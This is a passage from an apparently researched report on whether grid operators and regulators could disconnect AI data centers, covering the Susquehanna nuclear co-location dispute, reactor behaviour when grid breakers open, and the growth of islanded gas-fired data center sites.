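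The companies are right that PJM owes such a data center nothing and can refuse to supply it after a generator failure, unlike a customer with firm service. But "off the network" describes only the contract and the meter. The data center can still physically draw power from the grid, as happened accidentally at Susquehanna in November 2023.

Automatic separation also would not help a grid operator who wanted to stop the computing while the generator was running normally, because the relays respond only to a failure.

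If the argument about state law is correct, authority over the data center moves to the state. FERC might be unable to order the data center to be disconnected, but a state could if it had passed a suitable law. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, asked FERC to leave the state free to make its own policy on these arrangements.

### Isolation is an illusion

PJM's market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, thought the companies had mistaken an accounting arrangement for physical separation. It told FERC that the Susquehanna filing rested on the "illusion" that a data center at a nuclear plant can be fully isolated from the grid. It said the new clauses made the data center's dependence on the grid clearer, because they listed the reliability problems that a truly separate data center would not cause.

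The monitor listed what the data center would still get from the grid, as Utility Dive also reported:

- Frequency control, which keeps generators turning at the right speed as demand changes.
- Reactive support, which holds the voltage steady.
- Reserves, including spinning reserves, which are generators already running with output to spare.
- Black start, the ability to restart a power system after a blackout without outside electricity.
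- PJM's own administration of the system.

Weaver, a witness for Exelon and AEP, gave the engineering details in an affidavit that FERC described. A data center's demand varies, so some generator has to raise and lower its output to match. Nuclear plants typically do not do this, so other plants on PJM's system have to. Weaver added that Susquehanna could not provide black start or enough reactive support, and had not explained where its operating reserves would come from.

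Exelon and AEP then argued more broadly that the data center depends on the grid even if it never draws grid power directly, because the nuclear plant that supplies it needs electricity from the grid and cannot run as an island. If the arrangement really did not use the grid, they said, the site should disconnect, which would settle every issue in the case, but it could not. In their view, the data center differed from an ordinary customer only in the position of its meter, which affects how power is accounted for but not how it physically flows.

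Others in the region agreed with much of this. PJM told a Maryland hearing in September 2024 that a co-located load "benefits from the use of the transmission system and ancillary services" under any configuration, according to the passage that Exelon and AEP quoted to FERC. In the Susquehanna case, PJM said only that the agreement did not settle whether the data center was using such services. Two months later, however, Bresler said a generator could not serve its data center unless the grid around it stayed reliable, so the data center should pay its share of ancillary services. The state regulators in PJM's region made a similar point in OPSI's *Post Technical Conference Comments of the Organization of PJM States, Inc* (2024), writing that without "total separation" from the grid, co-located loads will keep relying on lines that ordinary customers paid for over decades.

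These parties were all arguing about bills, and none proposed using the dependence to shut down a data center. But if they are right, the grid operator still has leverage over any data center whose generator needs the grid.

Constellation replies that the generator is the one using the grid's services. That is a reasonable argument about who should be billed, but a poor one about whether the grid operator can cut off the data center. If a reactor cannot run without the grid, disconnecting it will stop its output to the data center, regardless of who pays for frequency control.

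PJM's control over a co-located data center depends on the grid service involved. Everything on that part of the grid shares frequency control and reactive support, so PJM can withhold them from one data center only by disconnecting the whole plant. If the generator fails, the data center needs reserves, which PJM can decline to provide. If the plant has gone dark and cannot restart by itself, it needs black start service, and whoever controls the line to it can keep it offline.

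Opening the connection would also cost the grid about 2,200 megawatts of supply if both Susquehanna reactors were at full power and 300 megawatts were going to the data center. A grid operator would hesitate to do that during a shortage, and a nuclear plant also needs power from the grid for safety.

### Where the views part

The three sides disagree partly because they are discussing different things. A data center can be invisible to the utility's control room, owed no service under its contract, and physically dependent on the grid, all at once. The rest of the disagreement is over several questions of fact and law.

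Exelon, AEP and the market monitor say a nuclear plant cannot keep running once it is disconnected from the grid. If they are right, the transmission owner can stop the plant from supplying the data center by opening its breakers, though this also shuts down the plant. If a plant can reduce its output and keep feeding the data center, opening the breakers leaves the computers running. The arguments in the 2024 case concerned one nuclear plant and are little guide to gas plants, many of which can change their output more easily.

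A breaker is of limited use if nobody has the legal authority to order it opened. On Constellation and Vistra's reading of the law, that authority would lie with the states. PJM can shed load only to protect reliability. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding requirements about stopping AI systems in only seven. He found no AI-specific American instrument that settles how to stop a running system, and he proposes an emergency power to order interruption at the infrastructure level. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) defines an "Off Switch" for AI as technical, legal and institutional infrastructure.

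The market monitor's argument applies only to sites synchronised with the grid. An islanded site has no grid connection to open and no grid service to lose, so people who worry about losing the ability to disconnect data centers are right about the grid operator. This exception is small if islanded sites are rare, but if AI companies are building many of them, plans that rely on disconnecting data centers from the grid will miss a growing share of the computing.

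**Would a grid cut stop an ordinary data center either?** Co-location can only take away control that the grid operator already had. According to Energy Central's *Is data center flexibility a 'regulatory fiction'?*, the market monitor reported that PJM lacks the technical ability to direct specific data centers as it directs power plants, although ERCOT in Texas can. Even if the local utility opened its breaker, the data center would switch to its own backup power. *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026), a review of energy storage, explains that batteries respond first when utility power fails and that backup generators start within seconds. The computers could then keep running until the fuel ran out or someone shut down the generators, which belong to the data center.

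## Whether a nuclear plant can keep a data center running without the grid

Exelon, AEP and PJM's market monitor argued that a nuclear plant cannot run without the grid. They were probably right about the data center that Talen had permission to connect at Susquehanna. If a reactor at full power suddenly loses the grid, it usually shuts down, and the data center loses its normal supply. A reactor might keep running if the data center were large enough to use most of its output, and some newer reactor designs might also keep running.

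### Why a reactor needs power from outside

Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops because the radioactive material in it continues to decay. Pumps have to carry that heat away, but a reactor that has just shut down generates no electricity to run them, so the plant draws power from the grid, which the industry calls offsite power.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, requires this offsite supply under a design rule called Criterion 17. According to NRC's *10 CFR 50 App A*, two physically independent circuits must connect the transmission network to the plant's distribution system. They may share a switchyard, but the design must make it unlikely that both fail together. NRC's *Item A-35* explains that the offsite supply must have enough capacity to protect the fuel and keep the core cool in an accident.

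Batteries and diesel generators back up the offsite supply. Susquehanna's two reactors share five diesel generators, which were never meant to power a data center. According to NRC staff, even with one generator out of service, the others can run the emergency equipment at one reactor and safely shut down the other.

The NRC also attaches operating limits, called technical specifications, to each reactor's license. Under the standard version, a plant that loses one of its two offsite circuits has 72 hours to restore it. If it loses both, it has 24 hours to restore one. An operator who misses the deadline must shut the reactor down, typically within another 6 to 12 hours, although the NRC has allowed some plants longer. So even a reactor that could physically run without the grid would normally have to stop within about a day and a half.

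These limits apply to the circuits that bring power in. Depending on the switchyard's layout, a transmission owner might be able to open the breakers that carry the plant's output and leave the incoming circuits live. The reactor's safety systems would keep their incoming power, so the deadlines would not apply. But the generator would lose most of its load, which is usually enough to stop the reactor.

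### What happens when the breakers open at full power

Steam from the reactor drives a turbine, which turns the generator. The generator's electrical load resists the turbine's rotation. If the breakers to the grid open, most of that load disappears while the steam keeps flowing, so the turbine starts to speed up.

Engineers call this a generator load rejection. Susquehanna SES's *Increase in Reactor Pressure*, a chapter of the plant's safety analysis report, describes what follows:

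1. Relays detect the lost load and close the valves that admit steam to the turbine, before its speed has measurably changed. The valves take about 0.15 seconds to close.
2. The steam has nowhere to go, so pressure in the reactor rises. Susquehanna's reactors boil water in the core, and the higher pressure collapses some of the steam bubbles there, which briefly increases the reactor's power.
3. If the reactor was above 26 percent power, the closing of the valves triggers a scram, an automatic shutdown in which control rods enter the core. The pumps that circulate water through the core also trip, which reduces power further.
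4. Bypass valves send steam around the turbine to the condenser, which turns it back into water. If the pressure still rises too far, relief valves discharge steam into a pool inside the containment.

With no steam reaching the turbine, the generator stops supplying the data center.

Losing the offsite circuits as well is harder on the plant, but the result for the data center is the same. According to Susquehanna SES, the main steam lines begin to close after about two seconds because their controls have lost power, and the feedwater pumps trip after about four seconds. Operators then have to check that the emergency diesels have started.

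The safety report classes both events as incidents of "moderate frequency", so the plant's design already allows for what would happen if a grid operator opened the breakers. But EPRI's *Advanced Nuclear Technology* (2025), a guide to co-location from the electricity industry's research institute, says that plants are designed for a limited number of such events over their lives. It adds that trips carry some safety risk and can affect grid stability. For these reasons, nobody is likely to rehearse this kind of disconnection at full power.

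Other reactors can tolerate larger losses of load. EPRI cites Westinghouse training material in which a plant trips if it loses more than 50 percent of its load. According to the Nautilus Institute (2015), plants in most countries generally keep running through a limited loss of load, but a more serious grid disturbance trips the reactor and leaves the plant on batteries and emergency generators.

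### House-load operation

Some plants abroad can disconnect from the grid without shutting down. In this mode, called house-load operation, the reactor reduces its power, bypass valves divert the surplus steam around the turbine, and the generator supplies only the plant's own pumps and controls. The plant stays ready to reconnect and doesn't have to rely on diesel generators.

Some South Korean reactors can do this. The European Utility Requirements (2016), a specification that European power companies use for new reactors, covers how long house-load operation should last and how many times a plant should be able to switch to it. A separate section covers island operation, in which a plant supplies a local network cut off from the main grid. A reactor feeding only a data center would be closer to island operation, since it would have to follow the demand of a large outside customer.

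Operating US plants generally do not work this way, and in Susquehanna's analysis, a load rejection at high power leads to a scram. Newer designs may differ. EPRI says its requirements for advanced light-water reactors call for them to withstand a 100 percent loss of load without a reactor trip. Two reactors of that generation, both Westinghouse AP1000s, run at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. Even there, staying on after a loss of load is only the first step towards running a data center for days.

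### A worked example with Susquehanna's figures

Whether a reactor can keep running after losing the grid depends largely on how much steam its bypass valves can carry. According to an NRC review plan, a plant can accept a sudden drop in load up to the capacity of its bypass system without tripping the reactor or the turbine.

At Susquehanna, the capacity of the bypass valves appears to be about 26 percent of full power. Below that level, according to the safety report, the plant blocks the automatic scram on a turbine trip because the bypass can handle the trip without a reactor shutdown. This figure is only an estimate of the valves' capacity, since it is a setting for the trip signals and not the valves' rated flow. For a 1,260-megawatt unit, it corresponds to about 330 megawatts of electricity.

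The table compares this with three sizes of data center, each supplied by one reactor at full power. One is the 150 megawatts per reactor that the existing agreement allows. The other two are the totals PJM and Talen discussed for the whole site.

| Data center on one reactor | Share of the unit's output | Load lost if the grid connection opens | Compared with a bypass capacity of about 26 percent |
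|---|---|---|---|
| 150 MW | 12 percent | 1,110 MW, or 88 percent | More than three times as much |
| 480 MW | 38 percent | 780 MW, or 62 percent | More than twice as much |
| 960 MW | 76 percent | 300 MW, or 24 percent | Just within it |

With 150 or 480 megawatts, the bypass could not absorb the surplus and the reactor would shut down. The data center would then need its own backup power or the other reactor. During the November 2023 outage, Talen had expected the other reactor to take over, so PPL might have to disconnect both units to be sure of cutting off the data center's nuclear supply.

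The 960-megawatt case is less certain. On these figures the reactor might keep running, because the data center would still be using three-quarters of its output. EPRI notes more generally that a large load behind the meter could help prevent a trip when the grid is lost, depending on the design. But the margin is very small. Susquehanna SES lists the turbine generator's nominal output as 1,300 megawatts, and by that figure the loss would be 26 percent. The safety report also says that the turbine valves close quickly after any "significant" loss of load, which might include this one. If Talen divided the 960 megawatts evenly between the two reactors, each would lose 62 percent of its load and trip.

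A reactor that survived the first few seconds would then have to match the data center's demand by itself, but EPRI notes that nuclear plants typically run at fixed power levels. The data center might also react to the disturbance by switching to its own batteries, which would remove the reactor's remaining load and probably trip it.

If Talen knew a cut was coming, it could improve the odds by reducing the reactor's power first. At 26 percent power, a unit makes about 330 megawatts. With a 150-megawatt data center attached, losing the grid would remove only about 180 megawatts of load, well within what the bypass can handle. According to the safety report, a reactor at low power can avoid a scram after a turbine trip if outside power is available for the plant's equipment. But a turbine trip stops the generator, so the data center could lose power even if the reactor stayed on. To keep supplying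 the data center, the generator would have to hold its own speed without the grid, and the plant's analysis of these events doesn't provide for that.

Opening one unit's grid connection to stop 150 megawatts of computing would take 1,110 megawatts from the grid. Closing the breakers again would not bring that power back until operators had restarted the reactor. The Nautilus Institute lists a reactor trip that sets off a cascading grid collapse among the hazards of connecting nuclear plants to grids. It was especially concerned about countries with unstable grids, whereas a large system like PJM plans for the sudden loss of a big generator.

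Disconnecting a reactor that supplies a 960-megawatt data center would take only 300 megawatts from the grid, but the data center might keep running. The larger the data center is compared with its reactor, the less power the grid loses and the less likely the disconnection is to shut the data center down.

Opening the data center's own breaker would avoid the problem, because the reactor could keep running and send the extra power to the grid if the lines had room for it. But when the data center is behind the meter, the transmission owner does not control that breaker.

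### The safety review of a co-located data center

The owner of a nuclear plant does not always need the NRC's permission to connect a data center. Under 10 CFR 50.59, the owner checks whether a design change stays within set limits, and has to apply to the NRC for a license amendment only if it does not. Idaho National Laboratory (2024) explained this process in a study of hydrogen production at nuclear plants.

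*Considerations for Behind-the-Meter Large Electrical Loads* (Klein, 2025) outlines what an EPRI study of such connections would cover, including the plant's protective relays, its electrical stability, the effect of suddenly losing the data center's load, the requirements for offsite power and the 50.59 assessment. EPRI's guide also cites a 2022 Talen submission to the NRC about potential environmental issues at Susquehanna.

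This kind of review treats the data center as a possible hazard to the reactor. EPRI warns that if a data center behind the meter suddenly stops drawing power, the rest of the grid may not absorb the surplus, and the reactor could trip more easily than if the data center were an ordinary grid customer. At Susquehanna, a sudden loss of 150 megawatts of demand would be within the bypass capacity even if the grid absorbed none of it, but a loss of 480 megawatts from one reactor would exceed that capacity.

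The review covers whether the plant can safely lose the data center, which is useful to anyone who might want to switch the data center off. It does not cover who should be able to order that. The review could also reveal an attempt to make a site independent of the grid, because an owner who wanted the reactor to keep powering the data center after losing the grid would probably have to change the plant's controls and safety analysis. The NRC would have to approve any of those changes that went beyond the 50.59 limits.

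### How the recent nuclear deals are connected

Technology companies have signed many nuclear contracts since Amazon bought the Susquehanna campus, but most do not put a data center behind a reactor's meter. Companies usually sign power purchase agreements, which are long-term contracts to buy electricity from a generator. According to EPRI, most such agreements are "virtual", meaning that the two sides exchange payments while the buyer gets its electricity in the ordinary way. A power purchase agreement can also cover supply behind the meter, so the type of contract does not determine how the data center is connected.

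Google's agreement with Constellation is almost certainly for power delivered through the grid. *Google Deal Backs 890 MW of Constellation Nuclear Uprates* (Patel, 2026) reports that the 20-year agreement covers uprates, or increases in output, at 11 existing reactors in PJM. EPRI considers a connection behind the meter practical up to about five miles from the plant, so Google would need a data center near each plant to take the power directly.

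Amazon's newest deal is harder to classify. In September 2026, Constellation (2026) announced a 20-year power purchase agreement with Amazon that will add 190 megawatts at the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland. Walton (2026), in *Constellation, Google strike 890-MW nuclear deal in PJM*, put the combined expansions behind the Google and Amazon agreements at almost 1.1 gigawatts. A data center next to Calvert Cliffs is possible because Amazon's agreement concerns a single plant, but a power purchase agreement isn't evidence that Amazon plans one.

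Microsoft agreed to buy power from the Crane Clean Energy Center in Pennsylvania, the former Three Mile Island Unit 1, which Constellation is restarting. Gravel2Gavel's *Data Center Project Tracker* (2025) lists the Crane deal as a 20-year purchase agreement at about $100 per megawatt-hour. It labels Amazon's Susquehanna deal "Co-Location/Behind-the-Meter" but gives the Crane deal no such label, which suggests that Microsoft will take its power through the grid.

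Meta's contracts follow the same pattern. The company signed a long-term purchase agreement with Constellation in 2025 for the Clinton plant in Illinois, and one with Vistra in 2026 for plants in Ohio and Pennsylvania. All of these plants were already supplying the grid. According to Power Magazine, Vistra also discussed a data center deal at its Comanche Peak plant in Texas. It is less clear how a data center there would connect.

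Proctor (2026) reported in *Google, Georgia Power Have Deal to Support Nuclear Power Plant Uprates* that Google has also agreed to support uprates at two of Georgia Power's nuclear plants. Georgia Power both owns generation and serves retail customers, so Google has little reason to buy power behind the meter. EPRI notes that states with regulated energy markets may not permit such sales at all.

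Susquehanna is the only US nuclear plant known to have supplied a large data center behind its meter, and it is unclear whether Talen has since moved that data center to the front of the meter. At most one large US data center therefore still runs behind a reactor's meter. For all other large US data centers, how a reactor behaves without the grid does not affect whether a utility can disconnect them.

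### What small reactors could change

Developers also plan to supply data centers from small modular reactors, some of which are designed to depend much less on the grid. NRC staff recorded that the safety functions of NuScale's small reactor do not rely on electricity from the grid or the plant, and NuScale asked for an exemption from Criterion 17. If such a reactor could also withstand a full loss of load, neither of the main reasons Susquehanna needs the grid would apply.

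EPRI thinks a data center is unlikely to run from a nuclear plant with no grid connection, except in special cases such as remote sites. Most reactors have to stop for several days to refuel, and the data center needs power in the meantime. Some reactor designs can start without the grid, but this is undesirable. In reactors cooled by molten salt or liquid sodium, the coolant can also solidify if the plant loses the power to heat it, which could ruin the reactor. EPRI expects developers to keep a grid connection as backup or install several reactors. Idaho National Laboratory's model of a site with no grid connection uses twenty-one small reactors.

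No US data center runs on a small modular reactor yet. Udinmwen (2026) reported in November that no such reactor operates commercially in the country, in *US regulators authorize four modular reactors at an industrial site*. The four reactors in the headline are X-energy units for Dow's chemical plant in Texas.

The data center projects are at an earlier stage. According to AFIRE, an association of real estate investors, Sabey Data Centers signed a memorandum of understanding with the reactor developer TerraPower in January 2025. AFIRE also reports that Switch has an agreement with another developer, Oklo, that runs to 2044. Gravel2Gavel lists a plan by Google and Elementl Power for at least three sites of 600 megawatts each. These agreements do not establish whether any of the sites could run without the grid. The license applications should clarify this, since a reactor's safety case normally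 must explain how the plant responds to losing its load.

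## Gas-fired sites that run without the grid, and how many there are

A gas plant can power a data center without a grid connection. In Sterling, Virginia, the local utility told Vantage Data Centers that it could not connect a new site for many years, so Vantage trucked in eight gas turbines. The turbines started up in September 2025 and were supplying all of the site's power in mid-2026, according to *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants*, a newsletter from Cleanview, a research firm that tracks energy projects.

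A gas plant has neither of the constraints that tie Susquehanna's reactors to the grid. Its turbines stop producing heat soon after their fuel valves close, so it doesn't need outside power for safety, as a reactor does to cool its core. It can also follow the data center's demand by burning more or less gas. A sudden loss of load may still trip a turbine, but operators can often restart it within minutes, and these sites usually have many small machines instead of one large one.

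### Turbines, engines and fuel cells

Utilities that want a large gas plant usually build a combined-cycle plant, in which exhaust heat from a big gas turbine makes steam to drive a second turbine. Data center developers mostly avoid these because the big turbines have waiting lists of several years. Thomas's *Bypassing the Grid*, the longer report behind Cleanview's newsletter, found only one project that planned to use them on site. A single 400-megawatt turbine also needs another 400 megawatts in reserve, while a fleet of small machines can share a few spares.

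*How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025) compares the smaller gas-fired generators. Aeroderivative turbines are jet engines adapted for use on the ground. Each typically produces 30 to 60 megawatts and goes from cold to full output in 5 to 10 minutes. Industrial turbines are simpler and take about 20 minutes. Reciprocating engines have pistons, like a car's, and produce 3 to 20 megawatts each. Pandey and colleagues list their start-up time as 10 minutes, but Thomas reports that some Caterpillar models can go from zero to full load in about seven seconds.

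Fuel cells turn natural gas into electricity through a chemical reaction, without burning it. They cause much less local air pollution, which makes permits easier to get. Bloom Energy, the main supplier, doesn't advertise how fast its cells can change their output.

A site with no grid connection also has to be able to start its generators without outside power. Something has to spin a gas turbine before it can burn fuel, and without a grid, the electricity for that has to come from batteries or from a small engine that starts on its own. Thomas writes that Caterpillar's reciprocating engines can start in under 10 seconds with no supplementary equipment. A site with such engines does not need the grid's black start service, so a utility could not keep it shut down by refusing to re-energise its line.

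### Sizing a plant for 500 megawatts

The International Energy Agency estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that on-site gas plants need 30 to 70 percent more capacity than the data center's demand. By that estimate, a data center using 500 megawatts would need 650 to 850 megawatts of generating capacity.

Pandey and colleagues give examples that show where the extra goes. They describe a standard called N+1+1, which means enough machines to meet demand, plus cover for a sudden failure, plus cover for maintenance. For a 200-megawatt data center, they suggest twenty-six 11-megawatt engines or nine 30-megawatt turbines. Multiplied up to 500 megawatts, that gives:

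- **Engines:** 65 of them, or 715 megawatts. About 57 would run at 80 percent of their capacity, leaving eight spare.
- **Turbines:** 23 of them, or 690 megawatts. About 18 would run at 93 percent, leaving five spare.

Hot weather uses up much of this margin. According to *Dark Gigawatts*, a study by the infrastructure risk firm Occam Edge, aeroderivative turbines lose roughly a quarter of their rated output on a 113°F (45°C) afternoon. The 23 turbines would then produce about 518 megawatts, and the site would fall short if one failed. Pandey and colleagues suggest 10 or 11 turbines instead of nine in hot climates, which would mean 750 to 840 megawatts of capacity at the larger site.

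It also matters whether "500 megawatts" includes cooling. In Shackelford County, Texas, the developer Vantage is installing 2.3 gigawatts of engines at a campus whose computers use 1.4 gigawatts. Pandey and colleagues attribute most of the difference to cooling and only 10 to 17 percent to spare engines. At the same ratio, 500 megawatts of computers would need about 820 megawatts of engines.

An islanded data center has spare generators, so disabling one or two would not stop it. Occam Edge assumes that faults keep 3 to 5 percent of turbines out of service at any time, so a 41-turbine plant must be able to run with one or two missing. Opening a breaker that all the generators share, or cutting off the gas, would be a more effective way to stop the computing.

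### Coping with the swings of AI training

AI training is hard on a small power plant because thousands of processors work in step, drawing much more power while they calculate than while they exchange data. According to the IEA, the server load in an AI data center repeatedly swings by more than 50 percent of its rated capacity within a second.

Rapid changes in a data center's demand barely affect a large grid, but they do affect a generator running without one. Occam Edge reports that Vertiv, which makes power equipment for data centers, modelled one site where the load reaching the generators could change by only about 1 percent a second. If it changed faster, the generators' protection would treat the change as a fault and disconnect the load. At xAI's first data center in Memphis, demand fluctuated by 10 to 20 megawatts several times a second, which wears out turbine shafts. *What is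 So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) reports that xAI responded by installing 150 megawatts of Tesla batteries.

The batteries must deliver a lot of power but don't need to store much energy. Suppose a 500-megawatt data center's demand jumps by 250 megawatts and the generators can add only 5 megawatts a second. The generators catch up after 50 seconds, during which the batteries supply about 1.7 megawatt-hours. Developers usually buy far more storage than that because they also want backup power when a generator fails. For a 350-megawatt plant in Bowling Green, Ohio, the pipeline company Williams plans batteries that can deliver 339 megawatts for two hours.

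When a turbine trips, Occam Edge explains, capacitors in the servers respond within milliseconds, the building's backup batteries in under a second, and larger batteries at the plant within seconds. Spare turbines take over during the following minutes. A controller has to coordinate all of them. On the Hawaiian island of Kauai, for example, when a plant carrying 60 percent of the island's load tripped, batteries responded within 50 milliseconds and less than 4 percent of customers' load was lost. About two years later, Kauai lost generation at a single station and the whole island blacked out.

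A site that runs without the grid must also produce enough current during a short circuit for its breakers to detect the fault and open. Holbrook and colleagues report that engines and turbines deliver five to ten times their rated current into a fault, while batteries and fuel cells deliver at most about twice theirs. Some developers add heavy flywheels or synchronous condensers, which are generators that spin without fuel and help steady the voltage.

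Engineers disagree about how well off-grid power will work at data center scale. The energy investor Jigar Shah called it "a flimsy way to deploy AI" in Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026). Axios reported that an off-grid data center in Virginia lost its gas turbines for 24 hours in July 2026 and ran on diesel generators. This was probably Vantage's site, the only one in Virginia on Cleanview's list of operating projects. Occam Edge examined twelve projects and found no complete public plan for keeping the computers on through an equipment failure at any of them.

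Holbrook and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, which sells data to the industry, say that about 3 gigawatts of computing already runs behind the meter. Mines have also run on islanded power, without the grid, for decades. Some projects expect to have power 99 to 99.9 percent of the time while islanded, which would leave them without it for about 9 to 88 hours a year. Training can tolerate these outages because developers save their progress and resume. The outages are a problem for investors, but they don't give a grid operator any control. The Virginia site stayed on through its outage without using the grid.

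### When a gas site also has a grid connection

Many gas sites have a grid connection or plan to get one. If the transmission owner opens its breakers, the effect depends on how much of its own power the site can generate. Holbrook and colleagues describe different ways to supply a 1,000-megawatt data center. If it has 250 megawatts of generators and imports the rest, losing the grid leaves it 750 megawatts short. With 1,200 megawatts of generators, it has enough to keep running, whether its import limit is 250 megawatts or 1,000.

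A synchronised plant relies on the grid for stability and fault current. Even with enough generating capacity for the site, it may trip when the grid connection opens unless it has batteries and controls that can replace both immediately. Holbrook and colleagues call a connected site "islandable" if it can separate from the grid and keep running.

Developers have an ordinary reason to want the ability to run without the grid, since it protects the data center from blackouts. A site that began without the grid is especially likely to have this ability because the batteries and controls are already there.

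### What developers have built

| Site | Its own generation | Wiring | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, Memphis, Tennessee | Gas turbines and batteries | Islanded at first, now connected to the grid | Operating |
| Colossus 2, Memphis, with its plant in Southaven, Mississippi | 60 rented turbines, 1,445 MW | Behind the meter; the role of the grid is unclear | Operating |
| Stargate, Abilene, Texas | Ten turbines, 360 MW | Behind the meter, with grid supply | Partly operating |
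| Vantage, Sterling, Virginia | Eight turbines, 132 MW | Islanded, with a grid connection planned | Operating |
| Meta's Socrates plants, New Albany, Ohio | Two plants, each meant to deliver 200 MW | Islanded | Due to start by the third quarter |
| Joule, Millard County, Utah | 4,000 MW of engines on order | Islanded | No tenant by mid-year |

Colossus 1 is the clearest case of a site that started without the grid and later joined it. Elon Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX, would have had to wait years for utility power, so it brought in mobile gas generators in June 2024 and switched on the first group of processors by early September. Holbrook and colleagues call this bridge power and say developers usually want to join the grid eventually because a large system is cheaper and more reliable. Pandey and colleagues add that a connected site can also serve AI users, for whom interruptions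 are a bigger problem than they are in training. The old turbines can then replace diesel generators as backup. If xAI keeps enough of them, the utility will be able to disconnect the site but not stop its computers.

Colossus 2 is in Tennessee, but its power plant is just across the state line in Mississippi, which allowed portable turbines to run for up to 12 months without an air permit. In March 2026, Mississippi's Permit Board approved 41 permanent turbines with a capacity of about 1.2 gigawatts. The permit file, which Occam Edge obtained, showed that the site was running on 60 rented turbines of six types. Occam Edge says the Colossus complex combines grid power with its own generation, but does not say how much of either goes to Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a database of large computing sites, lists Colossus 2 as the world's largest AI data center.

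Abilene is the first site in Stargate, a project to build data centers for OpenAI. It was using about 0.6 gigawatts in April 2026, from a mix of on-site gas and the grid, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). Lockwood, who keeps notes on large computing sites, records that the developer, Crusoe, applied to build the gas plant as off-grid backup power. But Occam Edge found that in January 2025 Crusoe raised the expected running time of its GE turbines from 5,880 hours a year to 8,760, or every hour of the year. Thomas expects the turbines to move to backup once the grid connection is large enough. Abilene is a synchronised site if the turbines feed the same circuits as the grid, but if they feed separate buildings, part of the campus is an island.

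Among major companies' gas-fired sites, Meta's plants in Ohio come closest to running permanently without the grid. Williams is building two of them for Meta's New Albany campus. The southern one has 15 turbines and 15 engines, with a combined capacity of 306 megawatts, and is meant to deliver 200 megawatts. Thomas writes that the plants have "no grid connection at all", and an energy reporter interviewed in Texas Standard's *Texas becomes the epicenter of OpenAI's $500 billion Stargate Project* cited Williams and Meta as an example of companies that don't plan to connect. But Pandey and colleagues say that the local utility, AEP, still supplies most of Meta's computing in Ohio. AEP could probably cut off much of that computing, but not the buildings powered by Williams's plants.

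Meta seems less committed to staying off the grid elsewhere. Its Bowling Green plant will start without a grid connection, but it is a few hundred feet from a large substation, and Meta has promised to pay for new substations and transmission lines. In El Paso, 813 small generators will supply Meta's data center off the grid for five years, after which the local utility will probably ask to connect them.

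In Utah, Joule Capital Partners plans a campus that generates all its own power, with Caterpillar engines and batteries that can set the site's frequency themselves. Latitude Media described an earlier, smaller version as fully islanded from the local utility, Rocky Mountain Power. Joule expected 455 megawatts of equipment by late 2026, but the buildings would not be ready until 2027.

Holbrook and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that OpenAI's off-grid campus in Shackelford County was about to start operating. Its sister project in New Mexico, Jupiter, has had two setbacks. The state's top land official rejected a gas pipeline for the site in July, and the state supreme court paused the project's air-permit case in August.

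### How much capacity exists, and how much is only planned

Several organisations count data centers' own generation, and the largest total is more than ten times the smallest. Thomas combined air permits, company filings, utility filings and press releases, and used satellite images to check construction. *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double* (Martos, 2026) uses a database of gas plants kept by the nonprofit Global Energy Monitor. The energy research firm BloombergNEF used permits, news reports and company announcements, according to Bloomberg's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026).

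| Count | What it includes | Operating | Under construction | Total planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas, mid-2026 | 59 US data centers with generation behind the meter | 2.0 GW | 1.1 GW | About 90 GW, including operating plants |
| Martos, August 2026 | US gas plants built mainly for data centers | Not included | 16.9 GW | 189 GW |
| Bloomberg, March 2026 | On-site gas at data centers worldwide | 2 GW | About 7.5 GW | 114 GW |
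| Occam Edge, July 2026 | 12 US campuses that rely mainly on on-site power | Not established | Not established | 10.6 GW |

Much of the gap comes from definitions. Martos counts any gas plant built primarily for data centers, whether it is behind the meter or only "dedicated" to them. A dedicated plant can be on the public grid, where a utility could disconnect the data center in the usual way. Thomas counts only generation behind the meter, and counts it as under construction only if work on the power plant has begun. His figure rises from 1.1 to about 7.8 gigawatts when he includes sites where work on the data center has started but the generators may not have arrived.

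Official statistics can't yet show how many gas-fired data centers run without the grid. The Institute for Energy Research reported that the US Energy Information Administration was still running pilot surveys of data centers' energy use, due to finish in late September, and would then start developing a mandatory national survey. Epoch AI's database covers 86 sites with an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing, but it is designed to measure computing capacity, not to count off-grid power plants.

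Rabobank estimates that gas accounts for over 80 percent of the planned generation, which totals more than 130 gigawatts in the United States. Five manufacturers account for 94 percent of the equipment Thomas could identify, and the machines he describes from all five run on gas.

Only about 3.5 percent of the capacity in Thomas's count is operating or being built, and 60 percent exists only as announcements or early plans. The total has grown quickly from Cleanview's previous count of 46 data centers and 56 gigawatts. The American Public Power Association, which reported that earlier count, noted that developers often pursue several projects while intending to build only one. Fermi America describes its huge Texas project as under construction, but Cleanview's satellite images showed no noticeable work for months. The 4.5-gigawatt Homer City project in Pennsylvania, one of the largest proposals,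 had no main tenant by mid-2026.

A permit is also weak evidence that a plant will be built. Holbrook and colleagues found a proposed 560-megawatt fuel-cell plant in Texas whose developer paid a $900 fee and received authorisation in 26 days. They prefer to count binding equipment orders, which they put at 75 gigawatts. Orders are a better sign of commitment, but some buyers have ordered turbines without a site for them. If all of this equipment did reach data centers, it would serve about 44 to 58 gigawatts of demand, based on the IEA's allowance for spares.

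Forecasts for 2030 are lower than the totals for announced projects. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas to power data centers by then, mostly in the United States. The analytics firm Enverus estimates that behind-the-meter generation will serve 22.5 gigawatts of new US data center demand between 2026 and 2030, about 36 percent of all additions (reported in Haubert, 2026, *Behind-the-meter generation forecast*). These forecasts seem more reliable than the announced totals because, historically, about 30 percent of proposed US gas plants have reached operation, according to a figure from Thomas that Human Progress quotes from Axios.

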